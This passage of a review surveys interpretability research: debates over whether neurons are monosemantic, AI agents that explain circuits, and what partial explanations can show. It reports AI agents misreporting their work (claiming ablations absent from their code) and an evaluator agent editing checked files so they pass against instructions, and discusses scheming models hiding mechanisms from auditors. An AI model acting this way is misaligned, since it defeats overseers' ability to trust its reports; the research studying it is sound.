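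These labels all describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Labelling individual weights also takes many requests to the labeller. At 100 requests per weight, a model with 10 million nonzero weights would need a billion. Labelling parts with larger roles would take fewer requests, which is one reason to look at neurons again.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in such a model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each direction as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

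Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against reading the numbers too precisely. They depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

He explains neurons that seem to have several meanings by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects as training proceeds. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, the things that share a neuron would be unrelated.

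If a neuron responds to unrelated items, its label must list every one, or researchers must first separate them with a sparse autoencoder. If the items are related, one short label may cover most of them, and researchers can study the neuron directly.

The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as a clear case of one neuron representing unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as a detector of pointed shapes should. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) adds that a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

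Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was interpretable, but he found 99–100% of those in the improved version easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixtures of unrelated things. These comparisons are better evidence than a single reinterpreted neuron, because each changed only the architecture or the size. However, they cover only image models, and most of the argument depends on people judging that a neuron makes sense.

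Such judgements are hard to check, because a long enough chain of associations can connect nearly any two things, and "iy" and "do it yourself" are already far apart. One safeguard is to follow a neuron through training, as Cammarata did, which shows the order in which the offshoots appeared. Another would be to predict the offshoots before looking for them.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

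Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The margin of error from sampling is only about four percentage points, and the change in standard since 2023 is a much bigger source of doubt.

| Rate | Model | What was counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure | Automated labelling of 307,200 neurons |
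| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | Random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job, with offshoots allowed | Preliminary audits |

In the 2023 test, a neuron with a clear meaning could fail because the labeller described it badly. A neuron could pass the 2026 test because its main uses seemed related, even if no short label would predict its activations accurately. The 90% figure also comes from a different model and counts positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one function each.

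The blogger thezvi also argues, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, though he considers the essay a solid contribution. Some of the rise on GPT-2 XL is probably real, since language models are much better at writing descriptions than they were in 2023, but measuring how much would require applying one standard to both sets of labels.

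### The companion paper

Cammarata wrote that he and his colleagues had found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that a companion paper would give more detail. Goodfire published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, on 10 November 2026. It studies a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its abstract gives no results for Kimi K3. The claim about the largest models therefore depends mainly on Cammarata's essay.

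Unlike the essay, the paper provides tests that a label can fail. AI agents wrote the labels after experimenting on the neurons, and a separate model used the labels in three ways.

In detection, the model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Because strong activations are rare, a model with this accuracy could still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is strongly active. Out of a million passages, it would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out about 50,000, so fewer than one in 50 of its picks would be right.

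In a harder test, which used simulation, the researchers ablated a neuron and then, in the range where it is highly active, put back the values that a language model had predicted from the label. This undid 73% of the reversible damage. The result is more informative than a correlation because it measures an effect on the model that contains the neuron, but it leaves over a quarter of that effect unexplained.

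In the third test, the model used a label to write new text intended to activate the neuron. It produced passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A label that only summarised a few examples would probably not have led to such passages. However, the test only covers the strongest activations, so a label can pass it while omitting other things the neuron responds to.

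Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the weaker activations matter in their model, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks each time the model ran raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of what the neurons contribute therefore comes from a small share of their activity, and an explanation covering only that share would be much shorter.

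They call the effect on the model's capabilities modest, but it is substantial by Greenblatt's standard. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier, a rise of 2.9% would make the model perform like one trained with about 56% of the compute, even before labels replaced any activations. An explanation that ignores the weak activations would then fall well short of his 90%, however good its labels were.

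Tigges and colleagues agree with the essay that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the others, but they describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. To determine whether two uses of a neuron differ, they looked at which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output in each context. This is less subjective than asking whether two kinds of text look alike.

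Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a conclusion related to Goodfire's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have several unrelated uses on different inputs. They also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

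Their results on facts are more encouraging than those of the Google DeepMind team that studied facts about athletes. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact may be stored across many neurons and still be at least partly interpretable.

### What other researchers made of the essay

Some of the praise for Cammarata's essay was extravagant. Thezvi quotes two OpenAI employees, one of whom thought it might be remembered "as a major moment in scientific history". OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026). OpenAI may therefore have had a commercial interest in Goodfire's work, though the praise could still be sincere.

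Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). He thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, seems to have reacted similarly, though this is second-hand. A post that thezvi quotes names him among the researchers who thought the essay was merely "fine".

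According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts had defended the field in 2025.

Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they haven't missed anything. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could play a dangerous role when active together with an unrelated neuron. Labels for individual neurons would not reveal this role, because it depends on the combination.

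Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, *Media Monitor* reports. This and a claim to understand most neurons could both be true, since ARC asks for much more than labels. ARC knew what five neurons did in its 16-neuron network, but that was not enough to derive the network's accuracy. A list of what each neuron responds to explains little about how the model reaches an answer.

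### Where labels go wrong

A label can be too broad. For one weight in Pythia-70m, the labeller described a group of "technical and structured delimiters" that included the full stop and the comma, which make up most of the punctuation in ordinary prose. Testing a label only on examples where the labelled part of the model is active will not catch this mistake, because a broad label predicts all of them correctly. The test also needs examples where that part is inactive, preferably ones that resemble the active examples, such as a dobermann's face for a detector of cats' faces.

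The opposite mistake is a label that fits only the strongest activations. Researchers usually show the labeller the passages that activate a neuron or feature most strongly, so it can't describe the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a sparse autoencoder feature that researchers had labelled "God". Such a feature might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Using features instead of neurons therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who wants a rough idea of what a passage is about can ignore the weak activations, but ruling out a hidden function requires checking them too.

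Labels can also describe what activates a part without describing what the part does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote one of the Gospels. The two contexts look unrelated until you consider the neuron's effect on the output, and an existing automated label for when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a similar case, in which his own tool seemed to find unrelated uses for the *Titanic* neuron. Often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words.

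A labeller may lack the right concept. A commenter on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who has barely studied thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction has a simple meaning, but the researcher would see only a puzzling mix of examples. A language model trained on most of the physics literature would do better than most people in this case, but it would have no such advantage with a concept that no person has ever named.

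The most worrying failure is that a good score may have nothing to do with what the model learned. Researchers can test for this by fitting a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a transformer with random, untrained weights and labelling the features in the usual way. On commonly reported averages, these features often do not score much worse than those of a trained transformer, even though the random network has learned nothing.

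One possible reason is that much of the structure is already in the text. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so some feature will respond to "import" and little else. The label "the word 'import'" would then be accurate and score highly. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but many others respond to single words, so an average over thousands of features can hide the difference between trained and random networks.

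Scores based on ablation are probably less vulnerable. Removing a weight or a neuron from an untrained network has no consistent effect on its loss, because its predictions are no better than guesses, so there is little damage for a label to explain. This favours the tests used by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, and by Tigges and colleagues. Judgements that a neuron has one main meaning don't have this advantage. Someone could check the 70% figure by having judges apply the same standard to 500 neurons in an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL, without telling them whether the network was trained. If the rate were close to 70%, the original figure would mostly reflect the structure of English text.

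## AI agents that analyse whole circuits

Explaining how a model reaches an answer, rather than just labelling its neurons, takes three steps: finding the parts that produce the behaviour, working out what each part does, and combining the results into an account of how the parts interact. Software now does most of the first step. In 2026, several groups used AI agents for the second. These agents are language models that run tools, read the results and decide what to try next. The third step is the least automated, and researchers have hardly begun to measure how well AI does it.

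### An agent repeats six published analyses

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it six circuits that people had already explained, including two for choosing the indirect object.

| What the model does | Model | Parts in the circuit | Groups in the published account |
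|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Chooses the indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completes a date range with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 |
| Completes a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalls the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalls what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

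The agent got the list of parts in advance, so it only had to explain and group them. It studied one part at a time, starting from 20 example prompts. It had tools to show which tokens an attention head attends to, convert a part's output directly into next-token probabilities (the logit lens), do activation patching, and list each token's position in a prompt. In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote down a few hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them, often with new prompts of its own. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each part. Claude then grouped the parts by comparing the finished descriptions, without further experiments.

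In one run, the agent studied a head in GPT-2 small that, in the published account, copies the recipient's name to the output. In the first results, the head attended strongly to whichever person was not giving the gift. The agent then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who has not acted, and that it works only for human names. This is close to the published description. The agent also said that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

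Haklay and colleagues scored the agent in three ways. First, GPT-5 matched the agent's explanation of each part of the circuit to the closest published description, and the score was the share of parts matched to the right group. Second, GPT-5 did the same with the agent's description of each group. For example, a group of three heads matched to the name-copying heads would score two thirds if only two of them belonged there. Third, ignoring the descriptions, they paired the agent's groups with the published groups to get the most overlap and counted the parts that fell in matching groups.

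The agent did fairly well on all three measures but usually did not reach full agreement. The tests are lenient because GPT-5 chose from a short list. The date-range circuit has only two groups, so random guesses would be right half the time.

A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed batch of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in a single pass, did about as well. Being able to design experiments did not consistently improve agreement with the published answers. It may still have improved the explanations in ways that these measures can't detect, because they compare only conclusions and don't assess how well the evidence supports them.

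### Why agreement with published answers can mislead

Some of the published answers are doubtful. The account of the Pythia circuit describes one head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head more accurately than the paper would have lost marks for it.

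The circuit for recalling what is in a box has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to the published account, 40 of its heads fetch the right object. In a test on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave that object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so in only 2% of cases. A head can contribute without giving the right object the most attention, so the description may still be right for some of the 28. But it clearly fits some heads much better than others.

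Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small without tools, it listed the groups of heads and their exact positions. The memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the circuit while analysing it and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary. GPT-5, the judge, had memorised parts of the paper too.

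An agent can guess how a published circuit works even if it doesn't remember it. Claude said it didn't recognise the box circuit, but from one example prompt it proposed steps much like the published ones. Few simple algorithms could do the task, and anyone who knows how transformers work could suggest the most likely one.

To test how much the experimental results mattered, the researchers mixed each one with a shuffled copy of itself. This should not affect an agent that relied only on memory. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit hardly changed until the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so Claude was relying at least partly on the evidence. Its resistance to moderate noise could come from memory, but the real pattern could also have still been visible. If a head gives the right name 0.85 of its attention, about 0.26 would remain on that name in every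 prompt at 70% noise, while the shuffled peak would probably fall in a different place each time.

### Swapping parts that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the model predicts. They exchange the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, separately from the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is then

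distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (*d*_QK + *d*_VO)

where each *d* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move after one of the exchanges. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For a single head, the score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.5. The score for a grouping is the average over its heads, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

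| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

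The agent's groups are more coherent than random ones on every circuit, but on average less coherent than the published groups, with the widest gap on the largest circuit. The agent's results also vary a lot between runs. The test could help pick out the better ones, because on four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published account.

Even the published groups score only 0.02 to 0.21. This may be partly because heads in different layers read information in different forms, so two heads could do the same job without being interchangeable. The test also doesn't measure whether descriptions are correct, so an agent that correctly groups three heads that copy names would get the same score even if it described them as detecting verbs.

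### Circuits with a known answer

Another way to avoid faulty and memorised answers is to use circuits whose parts have functions known from the start. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 small transformers of this kind, with 163 parts to explain. Each began as a short program, which software converted into a transformer. Further training made the weights look more natural but kept each step of the program in a known place. The researchers left out the indirect-object task because agents might remember it.

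One of these networks computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP block marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The agent gets a list of these parts and some example inputs and outputs. It must classify each part as one of five types, describe what the part does, and say what the whole network computes.

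The agent, HyVE, observes a part of the circuit, proposes a hypothesis and writes code for an experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Two language models scored each written answer, and the researchers kept the lower score. The last row of the table shows how often the agent's code ran without an error.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
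|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of part | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description of part | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Description of task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Of the 163 parts, 72 belong to the most common type, so an agent that always chose that type would score 0.44 on the first row. The descriptions are the harder test, and the best score on them is 0.59, in networks that average two parts each.

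Gemini described the tasks better than it described the parts, which is possible because an agent can often tell what a network computes from the examples alone. A correct description of the task is therefore poor evidence that the agent has worked out how the network performs it. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, it matched HyVE at describing them, with both scoring 0.767. But in 12 cases it only observed the network, without intervening on it, and in another 4 it inferred the task from the examples and never loaded the network.

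On a sample of 17 parts, nearly all the hypotheses from the three commercial models followed from what the agent had observed, but the agents had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the claim. In a network that flags spam words, an agent (the paper doesn't name the model) claimed that a block combined information from earlier tokens, then ran an experiment that didn't test that claim.

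HyVE was also tested on a circuit from an ordinary model, Llama 3 8B, which adds three numbers using ten heads and MLP blocks. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions right and two partly right, while GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often concluded that a part caused the answer when the part's output merely resembled it. One circuit is weak evidence for ranking the three models, but Gemini's fall from best to worst shows that a good score on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

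### Graphs that nobody had explained

The circuits discussed so far have at most 64 parts. Attribution graphs often have hundreds of nodes, which people group by hand according to their role. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave this task to GPT-5 mini using the simplest method they could. The model describes each feature, then groups the features by their descriptions. This costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features, whereas a person needs one to two hours to annotate a full graph.

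The automated groups of features were compared with groups from 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model was given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to find the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. This test favours the automated method, which uses the same feature descriptions to form its groups. When the model instead had to pick out passages of text that activate the group's features, it scored 82% for both.

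The method also found the intermediate step in questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of 100 cases, it formed a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. This is a good result, but researchers already knew the circuit's form. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found.

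Patel and colleagues then applied it to 1,000 graphs that no one had studied, made from snippets of Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each annotated graph was, and the researchers read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model continued the text "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text mentions no water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign of planning, but roads often follow rivers, so the words could have activated those features without any plan. In the other graph, the model was completing "the Academy Award for Best", and several award categories were active at once.

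Annotating all 1,000 graphs at five cents each would cost about $50. A person taking one to two hours per graph would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Screening is a promising use for automation because a mistaken group wastes only a few minutes of a researcher's time. However, nobody checked the other 990 graphs, so the trial doesn't show how many interesting ones the ratings missed.

Other researchers rely less on descriptions. *ADAG* groups neurons by which input tokens drive them and which next words they promote. It scores a description by how well a language model can use it to predict both. On the capitals question, automated descriptions did about as well as human ones at predicting what drives a group (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better at predicting what it promotes (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison may favour the automated descriptions, since the system writes several and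 keeps whichever scores best. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead runs the model on related prompts, uses fixed rules to sort features by how they respond, and tests the groups by swapping features. It points out that labels for individual features don't reveal how the features interact.

### Why correct labels don't add up to an explanation

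The behaviour of the indirect-object circuit depends on how its parts affect each other, and a list of labels for the parts leaves that out. In this circuit, a signal about the repeated name steers the name-copying heads away from "John". If the signal steered them towards "John" instead, labels such as "detects a repeated name" and "copies a name" would still be true, but the model would give the wrong answer.

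Current agents mostly leave out how information flows between the parts of a circuit. Haklay and colleagues' agent analyses each part on its own. HyVE does the same, then writes a short account of how information flows through the circuit, but Khan and colleagues didn't score that account. Patel and colleagues say that their method ignores the flow between features, even though the graph contains it.

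Errors in the labels are a separate problem. If each of the *n* labels is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each label is right | All 12 right | All 100 right | All 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 89% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 components that makes a verb agree with its subject. At 90% accuracy for each component, an explanation of that circuit would contain about 20 mistakes.

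Some mistakes would not matter, because some parts are redundant and others have little effect. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since Gemini's wrong descriptions of the addition circuit often came from the same misreading of the evidence. Shared mistakes make a perfect explanation somewhat more likely than the table suggests, but they also mean that a wrong explanation is wrong in many places at once, and its false labels may support each other.

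A common argument is that an agent analysing a whole circuit can catch wrong labels because neighbouring parts constrain one another. For example, if an attention head's output encodes which name is repeated, changing that output should redirect the heads that read from it. If it doesn't, at least one of the labels or the claimed connection is wrong. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, each part has three connections, and testing each connection independently exposes a wrong label half the time. Only one wrong label in eight would then go undetected. If the agent corrects every error it finds, the error rate drops to 1.25%. The chance that all 12 labels in a circuit are right rises from 28% to 86%, and for 100 labels it rises from almost zero to 28%.

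This shows that long explanations aren't hopeless, but it relies on invented numbers and on the tests failing independently. It also relies on agents testing the connections, which current agents mostly don't do. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation in this way, and the explanation's score fell as researchers added more specific claims. An agent working on 200 parts would need to find which labels caused such a fall.

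### What a person gains from an explanation that only an AI has read

If an agent did produce a correct explanation of a large model, hardly anyone would read it, since Greenblatt estimates it would be 100 million words long. People would have to use it by asking the AI for a summary, answers to particular questions, or predictions.

A summary requires the most trust, because the AI decides what to leave out. An answer to a question is easier to check if it comes with evidence, such as the names of the neurons involved and an ablation that anyone can repeat. Predictions are the easiest to check. If a person picks 50 predictions at random and all of them hold, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 6%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successful tests, and these might still miss a rare but dangerous behaviour.

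Correct predictions don't prove that an explanation is right. An AI that can run the model may get its predictions from doing so rather than from the explanation, much as Claude Code inferred tasks from examples. To test the explanation, we have to compare that AI with a similar one that lacks the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues made such a comparison for tools that read activations, and the tools didn't help.

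Checking the agent's work is another option, and it is already needed. Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued in a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that agents can now run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck is reviewing and trusting the results. He described one agent that reported ablations its code didn't contain, and another whose "validation" only checked whether a part was on a list of parts.

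Tan and his colleagues built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to find such problems. It reruns the code, compares the results with the claims, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents repeated published work in ten of them and pursued open questions in another ten, and people produced the rest. A human expert reviewed each piece with the same checklist.

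Over 90% of the research projects failed at least one reproducibility check, usually because some code didn't run. In one project, an agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full data, the correlation was 0.72.

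MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and raised 51 others. Agreement dropped to about 45% on average for versions that could only read, without running the code. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour on research by agents and about an hour on research by people, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

If all 138 problems were real, the experts found 87 (63%) and MechEvalAgent found 118 (86%), with 67 found by both. If each found problems independently of the other, there would be roughly 87 × 118 / 67 = 153 in total, and both would have missed about 15. Both probably miss the same subtle faults, which would make the true number higher. But some of the 51 problems that only MechEvalAgent found may be false alarms, because a check counted as failed if any one of three runs failed it.

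In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues nearly solved the problem by restricting its access to files and tightening the instructions. The evaluator also sometimes altered code that it was supposed to run unchanged. Tan said that his team didn't know how to evaluate such an evaluator. A third agent added to check it would itself need checking. It helps more that a person can easily confirm many of the evaluator's findings, such as a missing file or a number that changes when the code runs again. There is no similarly easy way to check a claim that an explanation leaves out nothing important.

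These faults look like carelessness or overconfidence. An AI that was deliberately hiding something would be harder to catch, because it could make its explanation accurate wherever it expected people to check. Tan suggests using interpretability research to study deliberate sabotage by agents, but the 30 projects were not designed to test for it.

### Whether automation lacks labour or good units

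Gao and colleagues think that automated interpretability has been held back more by a lack of good primitives than by a lack of labour. Primitives are the basic units and relations in which an explanation is written. On this view, even many agents would achieve little if they had to describe tangled neurons or features in vague phrases, and weight-sparse models could help by giving them simpler parts to work with.

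In two of the trials, labour was cheap, and more of it would not obviously have improved the result. Haklay and colleagues' agent gained no consistent benefit from running extra experiments after a single pass. GPT-5 mini could annotate graphs for a few cents each, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse.

The small networks with known circuits are evidence that good units aren't enough. Each part carried out a step of a short program, so a simple and correct description always existed, but the best agent scored only 0.59. Many failures came from ordinary bugs and incomplete experiments, which better agents or tools could fix without changing the units.

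A more informative trial would have one agent explain the same behaviour in a weight-sparse model and in a dense one, and compare how often its account of the whole circuit predicts the effect of a new intervention. None of these trials did that. The agents in the two largest studies worked with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which are much coarser units than the single neurons and weights in Gao and colleagues' circuits.

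## What incomplete explanations can and cannot be used for

Even if researchers never reach a complete fine-grained explanation of a language model, partial explanations can still support some claims about it. Researchers need one circuit that passes good tests to show that a model contains a certain mechanism, but they need to have explained nearly all of the model to show that it contains no hidden mechanism of some kind.

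### Claims of presence and claims of absence

The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted some of the full model's mistakes, which supports the claim that this mechanism is present in the model. That claim would hold even if we understood nothing else about the model.

Potts lists several findings like this that led to better AI systems. For example, discovering the attention heads behind induction helped engineers improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

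Safety often depends on claims that a model lacks something, such as a mechanism for deceiving its operators. Suppose researchers understood 97% of a model's neurons, roughly what Cammarata estimates for one model. The other 3% would be 30,000 neurons in every million, enough for 150 circuits the size of the one Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement.

Labelling 97% of a model's neurons could still miss a dangerous mechanism, because the unexplained 3% are not a random sample. A neuron that is active only on a very rare input gives a labeller few examples to work with, and a dangerous mechanism might consist of such neurons. If a hidden mechanism instead used ten neurons scattered at random, the chance that all ten fell in the unexplained 3% would be less than one in a quadrillion, and researchers would almost certainly have labelled most of them. Even then, as Nanda objected to Cammarata,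 each label could look harmless on its own.

Proofs about very small networks support claims that a mechanism is absent. If a network provably gets at least 95% of inputs right, no hidden mechanism can make it wrong on more than 5%. But the guaranteed accuracy drops quickly when the explanation is incomplete.

Failing to find a hidden mechanism is evidence, though not proof, that none exists. An auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden mechanism, and whose search would find it 80% of the time, should lower that estimate to about 2% after finding nothing. The search's detection rate is hard to know, however. Researchers can measure it for mechanisms they have planted, but natural ones may be harder to find.

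### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which pauses a program and shows the values of its variables. A programmer with a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once, instead of adding print statements and guessing from a few bits of information at a time. Gao thinks this advantage matters most when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming (hiding its real aims while appearing to cooperate).

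He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, just as software fixed by changing settings until it ran could break again. Developers who know why a method works can better predict which changes would break it.

His third argument is that the field can measure its progress by moving to stricter tests, such as substitution and causal scrubbing, even though nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. According to Gao, every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. They also have little incentive to use stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one looks no more impressive than an earlier circuit that passed an easier test. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

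As an example of progress, he compares the 2022 circuit for choosing the indirect object with newer circuits in weight-sparse models. Each head in the 2022 circuit has 64 channels, while the newer circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. He considers the behaviours similarly complex, but admits in a footnote that the newer circuits come from models trained to be readable. His next target is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He hopes that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

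The first two arguments are about the value of full understanding, not whether it is achievable, and Gao says it might be impossible. The third is more relevant to feasibility, but a score of zero doesn't show how far a method is from passing. Researchers could improve steadily on the weaker tests and still get stuck well short of full understanding.

### The objection that nobody can hold all the detail

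A commenter replying to Gao considered three versions of the goal and found a problem with each. In the first, a person understands the model well enough to answer any question about it without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI models absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all.

In the second version, the person can spend a long time on each question and look up only the relevant details. This doesn't help if the answer has to be perfect. Suppose somebody has traced how "Dear Ms Patel" leads a model to write "Yours sincerely". To be certain this happens in every letter to Ms Patel, they would have to show that nothing else in the model ever interferes, which means examining all of it.

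The third version requires only good approximate arguments, which might still be much more reliable than less ambitious methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this version, but now thinks that self-repair and "negative heads" make it hard in practice. They also ask why anyone would still call this reduced goal ambitious.

### How self-repair misleads researchers

Self-repair is a model's tendency to compensate when researchers switch off one of its parts, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Negative heads can have a similar effect. They lower the score of an answer that other heads promote, so they subtract less when researchers switch those other heads off. Normalisation can also contribute to self-repair.

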